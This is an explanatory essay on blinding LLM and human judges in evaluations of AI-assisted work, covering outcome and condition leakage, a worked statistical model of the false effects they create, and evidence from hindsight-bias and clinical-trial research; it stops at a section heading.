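# Blinding evaluators and designing falsifiable judges in evaluations of AI-assisted work

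## What does it mean for a judge to see the outcome?

Blinding means withholding facts that ought not to affect a score from whoever scores a piece of work or the effect of a treatment. Medical researchers use it to keep expectations out of their data. Researchers who study AI-assisted work need it for the same reason. They usually want to know whether AI improved the work, or why some AI-assisted projects succeed and others fail. No instrument can measure the soundness of a plan or the clarity of a report, so a person or a language model has to read the material and score it. If that judge already knows which projects succeeded or which reports had AI help, the scores may reflect that knowledge rather than the quality of the work.

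### Judges, logs and outcomes

The judge is the person or model that grades the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, lists three kinds of grader: code, models and people. Code is fast and reproducible but can check only narrow questions, such as whether a program passes its tests. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. Models can grade open-ended work at scale, though Anthropic advises checking their grades against those of human graders.

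An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate something. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function. Its inputs are an item to evaluate, the criteria, a format (one item at a time, a pair or a list) and sometimes a reference answer. Its output is a score, ranking or label, often with an explanation. The criteria usually come as a rubric, a written statement of what earns a high or low mark. Nothing in this setup restricts what the item contains, so if it is a long document, the judge gets all of it, including parts irrelevant to the criteria.

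For AI-assisted work, the item is often a session log, the full record of a person's exchange with an AI system during a task, including instructions, replies, changes to files, error messages, and usually some sign of how the task ended. The outcome is the result someone wants to explain, such as whether the software ever reached its users. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with the announcement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A judge that reads only the log may therefore see a false claim about the outcome, which can still sway the mark.

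A condition is the group a piece of work belongs to in a comparison, such as "done with AI" or "done without it". A causal claim is a statement that one thing made another happen, which implies that the result would have been different without it. "Good planning causes success" is a much stronger statement than "successful projects had better plans", because it implies that the same teams would have succeeded less often if they had planned worse.

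### What the judge may know depends on the question

Suppose that forty analysts each write a market report, half of them with an AI assistant, and a panel of editors scores the reports to test whether the assistant improved the work. The editors have to see the finished reports to judge them, but they must not know which ones were written with the assistant. An editor who finds machine-written prose hollow will mark a report down on learning that AI was involved, and an editor who is enthusiastic about AI may mark it up. This failure is called condition leakage. It occurs when a judge who is scoring the quality of a piece of work learns which condition it belongs to, in this case with or without AI. A label on the file is enough to cause it, and so is a closing line in which the assistant offers to expand on any of the points.

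Suppose all the work had AI help and the question is why some of it succeeded. The judge then scores a supposed cause of the result, such as the quality of the plan, the skill of the user or the care taken in checking, rather than the result itself. The evaluation should hide the outcome from the judge. Outcome leakage occurs when the judge learns how the work turned out while scoring the supposed cause.

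In a study of causes, the judge therefore should not see the finished product, even though the editors needed to see it. A research team that takes its precautions from medicine can easily miss this. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers in clinical trials most often withhold which treatment a patient received. This protects against condition leakage, but a team could remove every trace of AI from its files and still let the judge read how each project ended.

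Current practice makes outcome leakage easy. LLM judges increasingly score whole trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work and, according to *BabelJudge* (2026), include the final answer. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, researchers instead had an LLM judge assess each step using only the information the agent had at that point. They wanted to imitate a judge that has to warn of trouble while the work is still under way, but the restriction also prevents the judge from interpreting a step in light of what came after it.

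### Two hundred session logs

A software company has 200 session logs from coding projects that its staff did with an AI assistant. Half of the projects were released to users and half were not, and the company suspects that planning made the difference. It gives each complete log to an LLM judge, with a rubric that scores the quality of the plan from 1 (no discernible plan) to 5 (a clear goal, steps in a sensible order and a way of checking each step). The judge returns a score and a short justification. The released projects have a clearly higher average score, and the company concludes that good planning causes success.

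The company is invented, but researchers do draw conclusions about AI-assisted work from transcripts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports on sessions in which a model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used transcripts to estimate how much time coding agents save.

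The company's result looks like a measurement in most ways. The same judge scored every log on a fixed scale with written criteria, and two hundred cases are enough for a test of statistical significance. The judge justified each score by referring to actual passages of the plan. If the company runs the judge again, it will probably get similar scores, which is reassuring to anyone who has seen human reviewers disagree.

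Repeatable scores don't show that a judge is unbiased, though. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with scoring abstract qualities. Random error makes repeated scores differ, and a procedure with little of it is reliable. Systematic error pushes scores in a consistent direction and reduces validity, which is how well the scores reflect the concept being measured. If a judge always adds a point to the plans of projects that shipped, neither averaging five runs nor collecting another thousand logs will remove that point. A larger sample even makes the false difference more statistically significant.

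Suppose one user wrote a three-line plan and shipped the project, while another wrote a four-page plan and gave up after two weeks. Both cases should count against the company's theory, but a judge that has read the logs to the end can turn them into support for it. It can call the short plan focused and the long one over-elaborate, and add that the long plan failed to anticipate the database problem that ended the project. If the outcomes were swapped, it could call the short plan thin and the long one thorough. Each description can be defended from the text of the plan, so nobody who checks the justifications will find an obvious mistake.

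A plan's outcome can be evidence of its quality, since events do expose flaws that were present from the start. The company might therefore defend showing the judge the outcome, because a plan that fell apart at the second step was presumably bad and only someone who read on could know it. But plans also fail through bad luck, such as a budget cut or a supplier withdrawing its product, and a judge who works backwards from the failure will struggle to tell a flaw in the plan from bad luck. Also, if "good plan" partly means "plan that worked out", then the finding that good plans go with success is partly true by definition rather than something learned from the logs.

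The two averages could have come out equal if planning made no difference and the judge ignored the endings. But the company doesn't know whether its judge ignores endings, and did nothing to find out. A judge that responds to them would produce a gap in favour of the shipped projects whether or not planning matters, so the company can't tell how much of the gap comes from the plans and how much from the last page of the logs. Since it should have expected this gap either way, finding it gave no reason to believe the claim.

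### Blindfolds in 1784

Monaghan and colleagues define blinding as keeping one or more of the parties in a study from learning information that could influence its results. They treat it as a matter of degree, and count as many as eleven groups of people in a clinical trial from whom researchers might withhold some information.

A famous early case comes from Paris in 1784, when Louis XVI appointed a commission to examine "animal magnetism", an invisible fluid with which the physician Franz Anton Mesmer and his followers claimed to cure disease. Its members included Benjamin Franklin and Antoine Lavoisier. The commission's report, in the English translation that the Skeptics Society (2010) published, describes a woman who felt heat in her forehead, stomach or back when a magnetiser directed his hand there. The commissioners then blindfolded her. When the magnetiser worked on her stomach and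 back, she felt heat in her head and pain in her right leg, left eye and left ear. She felt much the same after they moved him aside and let her believe that he was still at work.

Her own account of her sensations was the measurement, and when her eyes were open it had reflected what she saw. One impressionable woman wouldn't prove much, but the commissioners repeated the trick on other people, including a man with medical training, and got the same kind of result.

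The commissioners had also refused to accept cures as evidence. Many patients recover without treatment, and they thought it absurd to use a method that would credit magnetism with all of those recoveries and so tend to prove it useful even if it did nothing. The company's method has the same defect, because it would credit planning with successes that would have happened without it.

Blinding predates the commission. *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* (Kaptchuk, 2011) traces it to exorcism rites of the late sixteenth century. The commission's example spread slowly. According to *The Early Use of Blinding in Therapeutic Clinical Research of Neurological Disorders* (2016), researchers did not use blinding routinely until the twentieth century.

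### An instrument that can fail

A theory is falsifiable, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, if some possible observation would contradict it. The idea can be extended to instruments, which make no claims but can be checked against known values. A thermometer in melting ice should show zero degrees Celsius, so one that shows twelve has failed. Likewise, a falsifiable judge is one whose users have fixed tests in advance that it would fail if its scores did not measure what they are supposed to measure.

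The commissioners ran a test of this sort in Franklin's garden. Mesmer's follower Charles Deslon magnetised one apricot tree, and a blindfolded boy of about twelve, whom Deslon had chosen for his sensitivity, was led to four other trees. He should have felt nothing at any of them, but at the fourth, about twenty-four feet from the magnetised tree, he lost consciousness. Deslon explained afterwards that all trees are naturally magnetic and that his presence had strengthened the effect. The commissioners answered that sensitive people would then risk convulsions whenever they walked into a garden. Because everyone had agreed beforehand which tree was supposed to work, Deslon's explanation was clearly an attempt to rescue his claim after the test had failed. The company had no equivalent of the four unmagnetised trees, since it never gave its judge a log whose correct score it already knew.

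Some builders of LLM judges run such checks. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents answer questions about videos, has a judge that scores the agents' trajectories without seeing the answer key. The correctness of the agents' answers could therefore serve as an outside check on the judge, and across 600 trajectories the scores tracked it. *AgentVidBench* also tested the judge on synthetic trajectories that were plausible only on the surface and could have fooled it. The judge gave these a mean score of 0.096, against 0.758 for the genuine ones, and the two sets of scores did not overlap.

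That is good evidence that the judge can recognise a fake, but it doesn't show whether the ending of a genuine trajectory would sway the judge. Testing that requires keeping the ending fixed and changing what came before. *trajectory-judge* (2026) does this to test whether an off-the-shelf judge can detect faults in an agent's process at all when they leave the final reply unchanged, since a judge that relies on endings would miss them.

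## How does the outcome reach the judge, and how large a false effect can it create?

The software company gave its judge complete logs, which showed the outcome at the end. Removing the ending might not have hidden it, because file names and earlier scores can also reveal a result. Even when the judge has no information about the outcome, the comparison can be biased if the researcher knew the results when choosing the rubric, the prompt or the cases.

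### What the judge reads

The log of a successful session usually ends with passing tests and a user message such as "perfect, merging now", while a failed one tends to break off in the middle of an error. Researchers who need to know the outcome look for these cues. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a prompt for sorting coding sessions into successes and failures, with a question about whether the user seemed satisfied and the instruction "Weigh the ending heavily." *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used a model to tag conversations for signals such as the user's frustration or positive feedback. Both are sensible ways to label an outcome, but a judge that is supposed to score the plan can pick up the same cues if it is given the same pages. Truncating the log only partly solves this, because a project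 in difficulty fills up with corrections and abandoned approaches long before it ends.

Metadata can reveal the outcome even when the company cuts every log down to the plan. If the company keeps the files in two folders, "released" and "archived", and passes the file path to the judge as an identifier, the path reveals the outcome. So can commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each saved change, such as "release 1.0" or "revert everything". The judge's justifications may not show that metadata influenced it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that labels saying who wrote a response, and when, changed which response a judge preferred, and that the judges' explanations often didn't mention the labels.

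Earlier scores are easy to leave in a judge's context because many evaluations work in stages. A cheap model flags sessions that look like failures, and a more careful one reviews them. If the second judge can see the flag, it starts with a verdict on the outcome. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived in a database migration, but a false note from an earlier screening led it to fail the run with a score of 0.70. Without the note, the score was 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) attached a low, randomly drawn "prior score" to 20 fixed texts. The ratings of seven out of eight models fell, by as much as 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale.

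The earlier result may even come from a different case. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the recorded outcomes of past cases and the facts of those cases influence a model's decision in opposite directions. A judge that keeps notes as it reads the company's logs could therefore learn from the first fifty that long plans tend to end badly, and mark down long plans in the rest. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines a version of this problem in which an agent writes itself a lesson after a failure that was pure chance, then reads it before its next decision.

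Some studies have one judge rate the supposed cause and the result from the same text. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, uses a model to label both the type of user and the success of the session. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), a single prompt gives the judge the correct solution to a statistics problem and has it mark a student's answer separately for correctness, explanation and reasoning. A judge that sees that the answer is wrong may search the reasoning for the mistake and object to steps it would otherwise have accepted. The rubric in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reasonably tells the judge not to base the reasoning score simply on whether the final answer is correct, but the judge still sees the answer.

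Psychologists call it a halo effect when one overall impression spreads across several ratings. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges compare answers on five criteria, including correctness, safety and style, and found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. Good answers may be good in several ways at once, but style and safety should differ more often than these correlations suggest. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) roughly halved the halo effect on Brazilian exam essays by asking about each criterion in a separate call. But if every call contains the whole log, the outcome can still influence the planning score.

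A judge's impression of one speaker can also affect its score for another. In *The judge gets flattered first*, johnsonjamesk describes a job simulation in which a candidate talks to an AI playing an angry client. One candidate worked on the problem and another merely agreed to remedies the client had proposed, yet the grader gave them almost the same score. With a prompt that was more explicit about whose words counted, the grader separated the two on a small test set. In a study of session logs, an assistant that did unusually well in the released projects could similarly make those projects' users look skilled.

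Giving the judge less information leaves fewer ways for the outcome to reach it. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), the model that scored developers' prompts received only the prompt and the rubric, so the rest of the conversation couldn't reveal how the work had turned out. Anything the researchers had built into the rubric would still have reached the model.

### What the researcher knew beforehand

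Suppose someone at the company read the released projects before writing the rubric, noticed that their plans often said how to check each step, and so made the rubric award points for checking. The released projects will then score higher even if the judge is perfectly blind, because the rubric was based on them.

This matters because a reader who compares enough features of the plans will find a pattern even if none is real. If twenty features are unrelated to success and to one another, the chance that at least one differs significantly between the two groups at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Testing the rubric on new logs would reveal the coincidence, but the company scores the same logs the rubric was based on. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines a related danger, that the text of a rubric may reveal the expected verdict before the judge has read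 any answer.

The outcome can also influence the judge more slowly, through revisions to its prompt. The company's first prompt produces a gap of 0.1 points between released and unreleased projects. Somebody reads a few justifications, decides that the judge scores vague plans too generously, and adds a sentence about vagueness. The gap grows to 0.2. After two more revisions it is 0.5, and the team stops because the judge now seems to assess planning well. Each change was a plausible improvement, but the team would not have looked for faults if the first prompt had produced a gap of 0.5, and it never looked for faults that made the gap too large.

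In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, then ran statistical tests on the labels. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. This figure describes what a researcher could find by searching for a significant result, not how often researchers do so. Even without such a search, the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 per cent of hypotheses, more often by missing real effects than by producing false ones.

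Choosing cases by how they ended brings the outcome into the evaluation before scoring begins. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents to establish where each chain of errors began and what caused it. A model drafted the annotations, and two people read each complete run and settled the labels. This is a good way to describe failures, but it can't show how often the same early mistakes occur in successful runs, and everyone involved knew there was a failure to explain. If the company asked its judge to look for planning mistakes only in the abandoned projects, the judge would surely find some, because most plans have flaws.

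### What the judge model learned in training

The outcome may already be in a judge model's training data. For example, a model rating the early design notes of a famous open-source program may recognise the program and draw on training text about its millions of users. Removing the outcome from the file would not prevent this. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that test questions and their answers can enter training data by many indirect routes, which researchers can rarely rule out. Experiments on judges have the same problem. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested models for hindsight with publicly available items, and cautions that their supposedly uninformed predictions may have drawn on memory.

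Sunkavalli checked for memorisation by giving each judge the first 150 words of an essay and comparing its continuation with the original, using invented essays as a control. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed any sign of memorisation. However, this test only detects recitation, and a model could know that a program became popular without being able to recite its design notes. Outcomes of the work in the company's private logs are fairly unlikely to reach the judge through training data, provided that no earlier model trained on those logs.

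### How large the false effect is

The false effect needs only a small model. Let Y be 1 for a released project and 0 for an unreleased one. Let Q be the true quality of the plan and e the judge's random error, which averages zero. Let k be the amount by which the judge shifts its rating when it knows that a project succeeded. The rating R is then

R = Q + kY + e

Suppose planning made no difference, so Q has the same average in both groups. The released projects receive an average rating of Q's average plus k, and the unreleased ones receive Q's average. The expected gap is k, which the company reports as the effect of planning but which comes entirely from the judge's shift. The gap is the same whether the judge marks successes up or failures down, since k is the difference between the two adjustments.

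Whether the gap looks convincing depends on how much the ratings vary. If Q + e has a standard deviation of 1 and each group contains n logs, the standard error of the gap is √(2/n), or 0.141 for 100 logs per group. The t statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when t exceeds about 2. A shift of one point gives a t of about 7.1, and a shift of 0.3 gives about 2.1.

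The correlation between rating and outcome follows in the same way. With two groups of equal size, Y has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the shift alone gives the ratings a standard deviation of k/2. Dividing this by their total standard deviation, √(1 + k²/4), gives a correlation of k/√(k² + 4).

| Judge's shift k | Correlation of rating with outcome | t with 100 logs per group | t with 1,000 logs per group |
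|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 7.1 | 22.4 |

These are expected values, so individual studies will come out somewhat higher or lower. With k = 0.3 and 100 logs in each group, a little over half of such studies would report a significant effect of planning where none exists. A judge could produce that shift on the company's five-point scale by adding one point to the plans of three in ten released projects. With a thousand logs in each group, even a shift of a tenth of a point is enough for a significant result.

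Even a careful judge can have a k above zero. Suppose it has read a plan and thinks a 3 and a 4 are equally likely to be the right rating. It also believes that plans worth a 4 succeed 70 per cent of the time and plans worth a 3 only 30 per cent. If it learns that the project succeeded, it should give the 4 a probability of 70 per cent, which makes its best estimate 3.7. After a failure its best estimate would be 3.3. The judge has reasoned correctly from its belief, and k is 0.4. If every plan left the judge in similar doubt, the company's 200 logs would give a t of about 2.8. But that effect would come from the judge's own belief that good plans succeed more often, which is what the company wanted to test.

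If planning does matter, and the plans of released projects are better by an average of d points, the measured gap becomes d + k, as long as the shift is the same for every plan. The company might have found a real effect but measured it at twice its true size, which would happen if k equaled d.

A systematic error creates a false effect only if it differs between the groups, which is called differential error. Sunkavalli compared twelve judges on the same 977 essays and found that the strictest and the most lenient differed by an average of 219 points on a scale of 1,000. If the company used one strict judge throughout, the strictness would lower both groups' scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. Differential error can arise without a leak. In the same study, moving from one version of a judge model to the next lowered scores by 133 points. If the company had scored its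 released projects before such an update and its unreleased ones afterwards, the update would have acted as k.

A similar calculation applies to a judge that rates cause and result together. The false effect is then a correlation between two ratings influenced by the same impression. On the Brazilian essays, the median correlation between sub-scores that the model of the ratings could not explain was 0.31 when one call produced all of them and 0.16 with separate calls. If two unrelated ratings of the company's 200 logs correlated at 0.31, t would be about 4.6, and at 0.16 it would be about 2.3. Essays aren't session logs, so the company's figures could be quite different, but separate calls may not remove a false finding even if they halve the correlation.

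### Why agreement doesn't reveal the shift

Averaging m runs of the same judge divides the variance of e by m but does not change k, so it can make a biased judge look more trustworthy.

Suppose that in the company's data the true quality of the plans accounts for a variance of 0.64 and random error for 0.36, which together give the standard deviation of 1 used above. Without a leak, the company's reliability figure, the correlation between two runs of the judge, would be 0.64. A leak with k = 1 raises it to 0.71, because the shift adds variance that both runs share. If the company then averages five runs, the correlation between two such averages is about 0.93. Averaging leaves the false gap at one point but raises its t from 7.1 to 8.4.

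Experiments on real judges also show that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Nine of Sunkavalli's twelve judges met the usual standard of self-consistency after one run, and the other three after two. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other. As Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two judges that repeated their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but clearly favoured answers for their position in a pair. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calculated that a majority vote needs 11 trials on average to have a 95 per cent probability of matching the verdict that the same judge reaches over 50 trials. That verdict is still the judge's own opinion, so matching it does not show that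 the judge is accurate.

More judges would help if their errors were independent. A standard formula estimates that n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes, and the formula implies that adding similar judges would never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right.

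Using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three frontier models from three providers. Each was right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Varying the prompt also adds little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and errors were more alike within a model family than across families. Hossain and colleagues did get more independent information by mixing frontier models with smaller open ones.

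None of these panels saw a leaked outcome, so we can't tell from the figures how similar the judges' values of k would be. The figures concern errors that vary from item to item, which a more varied panel does reduce. A leak's effect is harder to average away because every judge reads the same last page, and the panel's average rating includes the judges' average shift. That average shift would be zero only if some judges marked successful projects down about as much as others marked them up, and it's hard to see why they would.

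Researchers who use a panel may also count the same evidence several times. Five judges produce 1,000 scores for the company's 200 projects. If researchers treat these scores as 1,000 separate cases, a shift of 0.3 gives a t of about 4.7. If they count projects instead and assume that the judges' random errors are independent, t is 2.5. Hossain and colleagues compared the two ways of counting and found that up to 28 per cent of their comparisons showed a significant difference only with the inflated count.

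Agreement between human annotators has the same limits. The two annotators in *Failure as a Process* had a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.78 and 0.94, which is high for such difficult labels. Both had read the complete run and the same model's draft. They may have agreed because they traced the errors correctly, or because knowing the ending led both to the same plausible cause. Readers could tell which from the agreement only if one annotator hadn't known how the run ended.

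### Knowing which reports had AI help

Condition leakage has the same arithmetic, and here a randomised trial might seem to offer protection. Return to the forty analysts, and suppose that a coin toss decided which twenty got the AI assistant. Randomisation makes the two groups alike in skill, apart from chance. If the assistant improves a report by an average of T points, and the editors shift their scores by s when they know that a report had AI help, then

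measured effect = T + s

The coin toss can't remove s, because the shift occurs after the analysts have finished writing.

With 20 reports in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.32. Suppose the true effect is 0.4 points, which would give a t of about 1.3 and probably go unnoticed. If editors who are enthusiastic about AI add another 0.4, the measured effect rises to 0.8 and t to 2.5, so the trial would show a significant benefit twice as large as the real one. If editors who dislike machine-written prose subtract 0.4, the measured effect falls to zero. A trial that finds no benefit from AI therefore needs blind judges as much as one that finds a large benefit.

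The sign of s is still uncertain if a model replaces the editors. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels saying whose output a judge is reading can bias it in either direction. A general correction for the judge's mistakes doesn't settle the sign either if it assumes that the judge errs equally on both groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such a correction can make the worse of two systems look better, with high apparent confidence. Unless the researchers know the direction of their editors' bias, they can't present the measured effect as an upper or lower limit on the true one.

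## How much does knowing the outcome or the condition change human verdicts?

The calculations so far assumed values for k and s, which measure how much a judge's scores shift when the judge knows the outcome or the condition. Experiments on people give some idea of the real values. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect of knowing the outcome, while medical researchers have studied the effect of knowing the condition, because the person who examines a patient at the end of a trial often knows which treatment the patient received.

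### Hindsight

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended, and each group was told a different ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

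People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, compared with 57 per cent among people who had read that the British won. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21 per cent among people who didn't know the ending and 38 per cent among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff also asked how relevant each fact in the account was, and the answers depended on the ending people had read. Knowing the outcome could similarly affect how the software company's judge reads a plan.

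In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the ending to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates still leaned towards the ending they had read. Telling human judges in a rubric to disregard the outcome is much the same instruction, so it probably wouldn't be enough to remove the bias.

The finding has held up well. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60. Even the smaller effect is close to the 0.4 shift that was enough to produce a false finding in the company's 200 logs. However, estimating the chances of a historical event is a different task from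 scoring a plan.

### Judging a decision by its result

Scoring a plan or a piece of checking means evaluating a decision, which is closer to what Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In the first of their five studies, 20 students rated a series of mostly medical decisions on a seven-point scale from clearly correct to inexcusable. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision in two versions of the case, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died.

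In one study, participants rated a medical decision lower when the patient died. The other studies, some of which used gambles for money, found the same pattern in ratings of the decision maker's competence and in people's willingness to let that person decide for them. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should count generally said no, but their ratings still depended on the outcomes.

The design answers part of the company's possible defence, that a failure may reveal a flaw that was in the plan all along. Baron and Hershey told participants that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the 8 per cent risk. A death is therefore one of the results the physician had already allowed for, and it gives no further evidence about the quality of the decision. A participant would have to disregard the instructions to suspect that the physician had overlooked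 something about this patient.

The first study had a very small sample of twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found the bias again.

### The same patients, scored twice

In clinical trials, the best way to measure the effect of knowing the condition is to have two assessors score the same outcome in the same patients, with only one assessor knowing which treatment each patient received. Because the patients, treatments and random allocation are identical, any difference in the estimated treatment effect has to come from the assessment.

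Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors and had usable data, on 4,391 patients. The outcomes were binary, such as whether a wound had healed, and most of them required judgement. For each trial, they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and another from the unblinded ones. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number for whom it didn't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. An odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. A result below 1 means the treatment looked better to the assessors who knew who had received it.

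The average was 0.64. The same research group later reviewed trials that measured results on a scale and trials that measured the time until an event. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports all three estimates. The last column of the table shows what each estimate implies unblinded assessors would find, on average, for a treatment that does nothing.

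| Type of result | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | How a worthless treatment would look |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Ratio of odds ratios 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 39 failures per 100 treated patients, against 50 per 100 controls |
| Score on a scale | Difference in standardised mean differences −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06) | The average treated patient does better than about 59 per cent of controls |
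| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) | At any moment, the event occurs at a rate 27 per cent lower in the treated group |

The middle estimate is the easiest to compare with the example of the forty market reports because both are in standard deviations. The example assumed that knowing about the AI help shifts editors' scores by 0.4 standard deviations, while the trials suggest about 0.23. A shift of 0.23 would usually go unnoticed in a study of forty reports, but it would be enough for a significant result with about 150 reports in each group.

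Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on most patients, but a few misclassifications were enough to bias the binary estimate. In the 12 trials with suitable data, the assessors agreed on a median of 78 per cent of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3 per cent of patients per trial would have removed the bias. In a well-known multiple sclerosis trial cited by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have been enough to remove it.

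Compared with the blinded assessors, the unblinded assessors recorded 18 per cent fewer failures in the control groups and 35 per cent fewer in the treated groups. The bias comes from the difference between those two figures, which is a differential error.

The average is a poor guide to any particular trial, because results for single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. The bias might also have other causes, because the two assessors sometimes differed in more than what they knew. For example, one might be a nurse and the other a physician, or one might examine a wound directly while the other looked at a photograph. The researchers had identified five such differences in advance, and every trial had at least one. They had colleagues rate these problems from copies of the papers with every comparison between blinded and unblinded assessors blanked out, to keep the results from affecting the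 ratings. The researchers found no clear sign that the differences explained the bias.

The direction of the bias also varies. In some trials comparing oral and intravenous versions of the same drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection, unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous control, presumably because they expected it to work better. Page and colleagues list a ratio of hazard ratios of 1.33 for these trials, though the interval, from 0.98 to 1.82, just includes 1, which would mean no bias.

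### Trials compared with other trials

Most research on blinding uses meta-epidemiology, which collects trials of the same treatment and compares the average effects in those with and without blinded assessors. This method can draw on far more trials than comparisons within a single trial can, because very few trials have both blinded and unblinded assessors score the same patients.

Studies of this type often find no clear effect of unblinding. Page and colleagues combined four of them, which mixed objective results such as death with subjective ones, and found a ratio of odds ratios for unblinded assessors of 1.01, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.13. That would be hard to reconcile with an average exaggeration of 36 per cent.

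The evidence from dentistry is more mixed. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018) compared 540 trials of oral health treatments. Trials without blinded assessors reported effects only 0.06 standard deviations larger, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.18 that included zero. When neither patients nor assessors were blinded, effects were 0.19 standard deviations larger, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.32. The null result therefore applies only to assessor blinding considered alone. Patients who know their treatment may report more improvement or behave differently, and a comparison of whole trials can't easily separate this from the assessors' influence on the results.

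The largest challenge to the usual view of blinding is the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020). It covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses and considered the blinding of patients, treatment providers and assessors separately. Earlier work had often relied on the label "double blind", which researchers use to mean different things. In 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios for unblinded versus blinded assessors was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no average difference in the estimated treatment effect.

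Moustgaard and colleagues also graded how much judgement each result required, from low for heart rate to high for a depression scale. The ratio rose with subjectivity, from 0.94 for low to 1.05 for moderate and 1.10 for high. If unblinded assessors saw what they hoped to see, it should have fallen. The intervals are wide enough for the rise to be chance, but the results don't support the expected pattern. Adjusting for trial size, dropouts, or whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment made little difference.

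The researchers wrote that blinding might matter less than people believe, or that their method might have missed its effect. They recommended that trials keep blinding as a safeguard while others repeat the study.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

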